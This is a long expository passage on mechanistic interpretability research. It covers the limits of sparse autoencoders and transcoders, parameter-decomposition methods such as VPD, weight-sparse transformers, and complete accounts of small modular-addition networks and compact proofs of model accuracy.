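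A graph can also predict the correct output but show the wrong route to it. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. Because a cross-layer entry can write to several layers, an entry for A can supply both B and C directly, and the graph will omit the step from B to C. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The usual sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut, and the post reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they approximate, which makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on other data or after a change to its weights. The paper therefore decomposes the weights themselves.

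### No right size for the dictionary

An SAE's designer chooses how many entries its dictionary has, and that choice affects which features it finds. In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so larger dictionaries do not converge on one list of features. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

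Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every entry in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Entries that were similar to existing ones made the reconstruction worse, unless the researchers removed the entries they resembled.

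Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault: their entries can combine several simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first, and it split many of them into simpler pieces. An entry for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty, which favours using fewer entries at a time, helps explain this. A dictionary with six entries, for three colours and three shapes, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one, so the penalty can favour learning the combinations in a large SAE even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

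Description length is a better criterion than sparsity for deciding when to split a feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has one entry for A and one for B with a dictionary that has separate entries for A alone, B alone and both together. Suppose that A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. If they occur independently, recording which entries are active takes 0.94 bits per input with two entries and 0.95 with three, so splitting makes the description slightly longer. If B occurs in 90% of the inputs that contain A, two entries still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60, so splitting makes it shorter. A sparsity penalty favours three entries in both cases. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the dictionary that gave the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries contained nearly whole digits and denser ones contained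 small fragments.

But this criterion depends on how often things occur together in the data, and a network may well represent two things separately even if they usually appear together. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a single correct list of features exists.

A related fault is harder to spot. A feature that seems to activate on every word beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encodes its first letter. Anyone relying on the general feature's label would be wrong about such words without knowing it.

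### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the entries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries met this standard. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

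Many of the entries found in only one of the SAEs had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was unrelated to law. A single SAE therefore leaves out features that a reader would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

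How much the learned features vary between training runs depends on the method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust across two seeds, and other early comparisons on GPT-2 found that over 90% of dictionary entries were shared between runs. Those SAEs were smaller and used the older penalty on total activation strength. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty are more stable, and that longer training increases the overlap while larger dictionaries reduce it.

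Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the most detailed reply. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each entry of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Deleting stable entries did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable entries are active less often. Unstable entries also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and in 11% of the labels of stable entries.

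The unstable entries of different SAEs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same subspace of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs captured the same region but divided it differently. If so, a faithful account of that region would describe the subspace as a whole instead of treating each entry as a separate part. Days of the week may be an example. A group of SAE entries in GPT-2 arranges them in a circle, and a circle has no natural pair of axes.

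### Readable features in random networks

Even a stable entry might reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on both the random and the trained models, and had a language model label and test 100 entries from each SAE. Entries from the random and trained versions of the largest model scored about the same, though the trained versions of the smaller models scored higher than the random ones. When they gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, which destroyed the structure of the text, the scores fell to near chance.

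Text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve this structure. An SAE can then recover it and produce entries with accurate labels, such as one that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, in late layers as well as early ones, while entries from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust the scores, which measure whether an entry is easy to label, but it doesn't show that SAEs fail to find anything a network learned in training.

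In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, each dictionary entry started as a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training. The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
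|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting given concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even with this restriction, the partly random dictionaries could learn a good deal. An entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any other direction, compared with 0.02 by chance. But if the ordinary SAEs had found the network's own features exactly, we would expect them to outperform the partly random ones by more.

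*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing whether dictionary entries are faithful by activating them alone and looking for side effects, as well as by removing them. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to use SAEs to discover unknowns. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for this, because someone who notices an unexpected entry can test the idea it suggests by other means, whereas a complete description of the network needs the right parts.

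### When can the true features be recovered?

If few features are active at once, a network's activations can determine the strength of each feature uniquely. Suppose that the activations are h = Az, where the columns of A are the true feature directions and at most k of the strengths in z are nonzero. If two different lists of strengths z and z′ gave the same activations, then A(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries. This is impossible if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

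In the layer with two units and three features, any two feature directions are independent, but all three add up to zero. A feature can be recovered without ambiguity if only one is active at a time. Recovery fails if two can be active, because f₁ and f₂ at strength 1 produce the same activations as f₃ at strength −1.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends this reasoning to networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on hidden variables. If the layer being analyzed has at least as many units as there are independent combinations of variables that affect the labels, then at the optimum of training, the part of its activations that matters for classification is a linear function of those variables. If the variables are also sparse enough to meet the condition above, their values can be recovered from the activations, which gives dictionary learning a sound basis.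 If the layer has too few units, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and methods that look for fixed directions are no longer guaranteed to recover the variables.

These theorems show that true features can be recoverable, but an SAE may still fail to find them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. Any 100 random directions in such a space are linearly independent, so the data easily meet the theorems' condition. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each captured about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but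 another type, BatchTopK, recovered three.

In these experiments, a short, accurate description existed by construction, but most of the SAEs failed to find it. For a real network, nobody knows whether such a description exists, because nobody knows whether its activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Some researchers have started to change the network instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes training a language model further, together with an SAE whose entries must stay perpendicular to one another. Each activation vector then has only one description in terms of the entries, but that description applies to the altered model, not the original.

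## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activations rather than the weights that compute them. An engineer who finds a dictionary entry for a feature still doesn't know which weights produce it, or which to change to alter the network's behaviour. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights themselves into parameter components, which add up to the original weights and each implement one mechanism.

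*Interpretability in Parameter Space* illustrates the idea with a language model that has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered across many units and several layers. But one can write all the network's weights as one long list, and the mechanism as another list of the same length, with zeros for the weights that play no part in it. Subtracting the mechanism from the weights should change the output when the input concerns the colour of the sky, but not when it concerns French verbs.

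### Four requirements

A set of weights can be split into pieces in endless ways, so researchers need rules for choosing one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four rules. The components must add up to the original weights. The output for any one input must depend on only a few of them, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave that output unchanged. Each component must also be as simple as possible.

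A small matrix shows how the rules narrow the choice. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and only ever receives the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). With semicolons separating the rows, its weights split as follows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

Given (1, 1), the first component outputs (4, 4) and the second outputs (0, 0). Given (1, −1), the first outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (2, −2). Each input therefore needs only one component. One could also split the matrix by columns, into [3 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 3]. These add up to the same weights, but each input then needs both components. If the layer received (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the column split would be better. The weights alone do not determine the mechanisms, because the right split also depends on the inputs.

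Both components in the first split are outer products, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The component [2 2; 2 2] is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1). The row, V, determines what the component reads: it adds up the two activations. The column, U, determines what it writes: the sum multiplied by (2, 2). Current methods split every weight matrix W in this way:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

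where c numbers the components.

A matrix with two columns never needs more than two outer products to build it, but the methods allow more. The reason is superposition. In the earlier example of two units that represent three features, the matrix that reads the features has one row for each:

[1 0; −0.5 0.87; −0.5 −0.87].

Splitting the weight matrix by rows gives three components. When only the first feature is present, the second component's reading is −0.5. Removing part or all of that component moves the reading towards zero, which has no effect because the next step sets negative readings to zero. Each feature therefore needs only one component. With only two components, one would have to serve two features.

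### Three methods in sixteen months

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was as long as the full list of weights, so 100 components took up 100 times as much memory as the network. For each input, the method estimated how much each component contributed to the output, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the network's output.

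The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but only when the researchers chose k well, and nobody knows the right k for a real network. Gradients are also a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the long lists with outer products, which take up far less memory, and the gradient estimates with a direct test. A small second network predicts the importance g of each component for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, so that a component with importance 0 can shrink by any amount and one with importance 1 stays the same, and checks whether the output has changed. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importance, so the second network learns to assign high importance to a component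 only if the output depends on it. This method worked on harder toy networks than the first method could handle.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival approach, local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for directions in weight space, but by reconstructing gradients instead of weights.

In April 2026 *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* added an adversary that searches for the removals that do the most damage, in a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Testing removals in any combination matters because it can expose a decomposition that is only a look-up table. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each built to give the right output for its own text. Removing all the other components together would leave the output perfect, even though the components reveal nothing about the network.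 But if some of the others stay in place, they interfere and the output is wrong.

Random removals can miss such faults. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each shift an output by 0.1, half up and half down, so the shifts cancel. If each component shrinks by a random amount, the total typically moves by about 0.3. An adversary that removes the 50 downward shifts moves the total by 5. When the researchers trained without an adversary, some combinations of removals from the resulting decompositions made the output worse than random.

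An adversarial test can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused components always cause a little interference, which normally cancels. The adversary could make a good decomposition look bad by tuning the removals to one input. The researchers require it to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it exploits recurring faults rather than chance interference.

### A decomposed language model

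The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 matrices they decomposed, and the rest are in the tables that translate between tokens and activations. VPD used about 10,000 components, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in the text.

Each component consists of a row and a column, which together have at most 3,840 numbers. The 205 components in use therefore contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights, so the decomposition gives a shorter description when explaining one input at a time. All 10,000 components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so the complete decomposition may be no shorter than the original.

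| Components kept | Prediction error | Share of training after which the original model reached this error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

By the last measure, the components that VPD rates as important reproduce a much less trained model. The adversary did more damage. After 20 steps of searching, it found removals that changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means no change. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of components that VPD rates as unimportant are therefore essential to the output.

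The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the prediction error less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When both used the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance varied less with the objective used for testing.

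To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several passages that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder entries, provided they ignored importances below 0.1. This shows that people could label the components, but Heap and colleagues found that SAE entries from random networks can be easy to label too.

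VPD has a clearer advantage in feature splitting. When researchers increased the number of available components eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly every entry they had, whatever the dictionary's size. This suggests that the model has a definite number of components, but it doesn't show that VPD finds the same ones each time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of two VPD runs with different random seeds, in which the average cosine similarity between each component and its best match was only about 0.5.

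### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve this prediction with everything else removed. They found a set of six, which formed two chains.

The first chain starts at "princess", where components in the first layer respond to words associated with women, among other things. Attention components in the last layer carry this information to "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". The second chain starts at "lost". Its components respond to verbs and make a pronoun more likely to follow.

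The six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895, above the full model's 0.586. A faithful description of the model should not give a higher probability than the model does. When the adversary could restore any of the other components, fully or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six components are enough only if the components that raise the probability of other words are removed.

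When the researchers searched with the adversary switched on, they needed 150 components, which still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under the worst removals the adversary found. They did not try to interpret all 150. They suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same problem, because it tested a circuit by removing everything else at once.

The short account still helped the researchers discover that the model seems to default to "his" unless something in the sentence points to a woman. When they removed one attention component of the first chain from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his". For "The prince lost his crown", they found another six components, and these gave "his" even when the sentence was about a princess.

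### Rewriting a component

If a component reads and writes what its description implies, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. The researchers chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed its U to raise the probability of "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

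Ordinary training worked better than the hand edit when there was enough data. The researchers trained a small correction to the same matrix, using a standard technique called LoRA. With 947 examples, the correction had fewer side effects. With ten, it had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the task because a few components seemed to handle only emoticons.

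Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test on a twelve-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. They decomposed only the mechanisms behind two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and left the rest of each matrix in a single catch-all component. They then chose two pairs of components, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped what the components in each pair wrote. The edited models completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and most of their other predictions barely changed.

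The method did not train the components to keep working after such a swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it only on these two pairs. The result is therefore good evidence that the components work as described, though the behaviour consists of only two short memorised phrases. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit.

### Larger models

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that parameter decomposition has reached models with about 100 million parameters. The Gemma 2 models, for which researchers have published large collections of SAEs, are between ten and a thousand times larger. The largest model in Li's test of factual knowledge had about 24,000 times as many parameters as the model that VPD decomposed.

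Decomposing only part of a model takes less computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey isolated the components that process CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the whole four-layer model. A model made of only these 1,638 components behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and Python. However, networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task, and a decomposition may miss some of them if the others are enough to reproduce the output.

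In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. For a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, VPD's components scored 0.20 on the odd-one-out test, no better than guessing. Their own method, which ties each component to one feature in an SAE-like dictionary, scored 0.62. It drops two of VPD's training goals: that the components add up to the original weights, and that the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues report that adding these goals back had mixed or harmful effects.

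Their components are easier to label but lack VPD's safeguards against parts that reproduce the output without reflecting how the network works. They describe transcoders as a special case of their approach. Their comparison is a reason to doubt that VPD will work on larger models without changes, although they applied VPD to one matrix at a time, whereas its inventors designed it for whole networks.

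### Which description should be shortest?

VPD's developers concede that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. For example, suppose two components each send 0 or 1 to a unit that becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit detects whether at least one component sends a 1, and with a threshold of 1.5, it detects whether both do. When both send a 1, the same components are in use whichever threshold the unit has, but the computations differ.

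VPD's graphs show how strongly one component influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph without also running the model. The researchers have begun to study how components combine in the network's nonlinear steps, and early results suggest the combinations are simpler than they could have been.

Measuring the simplicity of one component is also difficult. An outer product is a simple object, but the researchers found some that did two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a component's use. If a component matters n times in a batch of text, the penalty is roughly

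n log₂(1 + n).

The penalty is about 4,480 for a component that matters 500 times and about 3,990 in total for two that matter 250 times each, so splitting the two jobs lowers the penalty. Description length also helps justify the penalty, because an error in a component does more damage the more often the network uses it, so frequently used components need more bits of precision. But the researchers say they have no reason to think this is the best measure, and nobody has a general one.

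VPD can list the weights relevant to producing the pronoun "her" in a small fraction of the space that the full network takes up, but the list has 150 components, and people still can't follow how all of them produce the word.

### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can also train a network to have fewer connections instead of decomposing a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so they hoped each unit would come to represent something simple.

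They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They removed a unit by fixing its activation at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. In the first layer, one signal is positive for any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark.

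Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, which it did, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This passes the mechanic's test of understanding, since the researchers worked out from the circuit which inputs would make the model fail.

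They worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and chose those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

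Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but it also lengthens the description, which must include the position of each nonzero weight. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

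Since sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a leading model, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges at each layer that convert one model's activations into the other's. In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the quotation mark's type from double to single, converted the change through the bridges, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

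The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second test, which concerned whether a line of code should end with a colon. In both tests, a signal in the sparse model had a counterpart in the dense model. But the tests did not trace the dense model's circuit, which might compute and use that signal in a much more tangled way.

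## Has any trained network been understood completely?

Researchers have explained how small language models close a quotation mark or choose a pronoun, but these models do thousands of other things. A complete account is more likely for a small network with a single task, especially one that people already know how to do. Not everyone in the field is seeking a complete account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations.

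### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers that start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models. It had one layer, four attention heads, an MLP of 512 units and about 227,000 parameters in all.

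The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

Memorised sums are no help with new ones, so the network must have learned a rule. Nanda and colleagues found it by rewriting the weights as sums of waves. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same with b. It then adds the two angles:

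cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, but the margin is tiny with a single value of k, with the correct answer scoring 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves peak together only at the correct answer. With equal weights, that answer would score 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

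Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The network produces 113 scores for each sum, or 1.4 million in total, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of their variance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The error rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

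The researchers also used this account to explain the grokking. They measured how well the half-trained network performed with only the five frequencies, and found that the adding circuit had formed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy rose when weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm", and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it "completely understandable". Both phrases describe the algorithm, not the whole network. About 5% of the variance in the scores does not follow the formula, and the network performs better when that part is removed, so the formula describes a slightly cleaner network than the real one. The researchers also showed that the MLP's activations contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb),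 but they did not show how the layer computes what the final scores require.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours. In one, they fixed the attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. Nanda's algorithm, which they call the clock, uses attention to help with the multiplication, and this network learned a different method.

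It takes the average of the two points on the circle. The midpoint's horizontal position is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the vertical position follows the same rule with sines. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is near, or which slice of the pizza it lies in. The scores are

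|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor does not appear in the clock's scores, so it can be used to tell the two formulas apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

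This network had circles, a few key frequencies and a peak at the right answer, so someone who checked only for those could easily have concluded that it used the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that used no circles. Small changes to a network's width, attention or starting weights could change the algorithm it learned. A complete account of one network may therefore be wrong about another that learned the same task from the same data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different circuits would share.

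### Rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues worked out what the MLP does by running it on every pair of numbers and recording the results. This description is correct, but it is no shorter than the layer's full list of inputs and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the weights produce those results in networks that use the pizza method.

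They found that each unit has its own angle φ. The unit's activation depends on cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), with negative values set to zero, and the unit adds to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). Adding up these contributions works like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

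where φ runs over the whole circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. No single unit has to multiply anything.

The weights fit this account closely. Each unit's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle, and the pattern held in another 150 networks. The input angles were less evenly spaced. For one frequency, gaps between neighbouring angles averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as random placement would give. Because of the integral, the exact angles hardly matter as long as there are enough of them all the way round the circle.

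Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at twice the main frequencies, where numbers opposite each other on the main circles coincide, but thought that these hardly affected the predictions. According to Yip and colleagues, the network uses the doubled frequencies to make up for the weakness of the pizza method.

This explanation appeared almost two years after the first, and it applies to networks with fixed attention on a 59-hour clock, not to the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

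Researchers can also miss a short description by analysing a network in the wrong terms. Networks that had learned to multiply on a clock seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that its network turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is found by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁵, is 5 on this clock, the same as the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies stood out.

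### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

Researchers have not agreed on what percentage of variance an explanation must account for to be complete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should permit a short proof whose guarantee is close to the true accuracy. Both conditions are needed, because running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding, though with an enormous amount of computation, and a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy requires no work.

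Researchers trained 151 networks, each from different random weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38. The head then copies what it attends to.

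A proof must hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value, much as VPD's adversary searches for the most damaging removals. But it can cover all 16.8 million inputs without checking most of them. For example, the network's output depends on a weighted average of the four numbers' contributions, so if the network is right on every sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on sequences that mix several others. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, four of which appear in the table. Unexplained dimensions are the values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, even if the explanation were correct.

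| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Separate attention from copying | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores without multiplying out the matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowered the guaranteed accuracy much more. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account better, which supports using tightness to measure how faithful the account is. But Gross and colleagues found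 no computationally efficient way to handle the copying step, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight.

They call the main obstacle compounding structureless noise. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, in which the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so ignoring everything else loses little. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying could shorten the proof further, but each simplification leaves a small error with no visible pattern. Nobody has a short description of how these errors combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. The calculated error then exceeds the real one by orders of magnitude, which makes the guarantee worthless.

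A rough calculation shows how this happens. Each multiplication adds up 32 terms. The total error is typically √32, or about 5.7, times a single error if the errors have random signs, but 32 times a single error if all the signs agree. The worst case is therefore about 5.7 times the typical case after one multiplication and about 180 times after three.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

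### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, is developing estimates of this kind. In January 2026, Jacob Hilton posted ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

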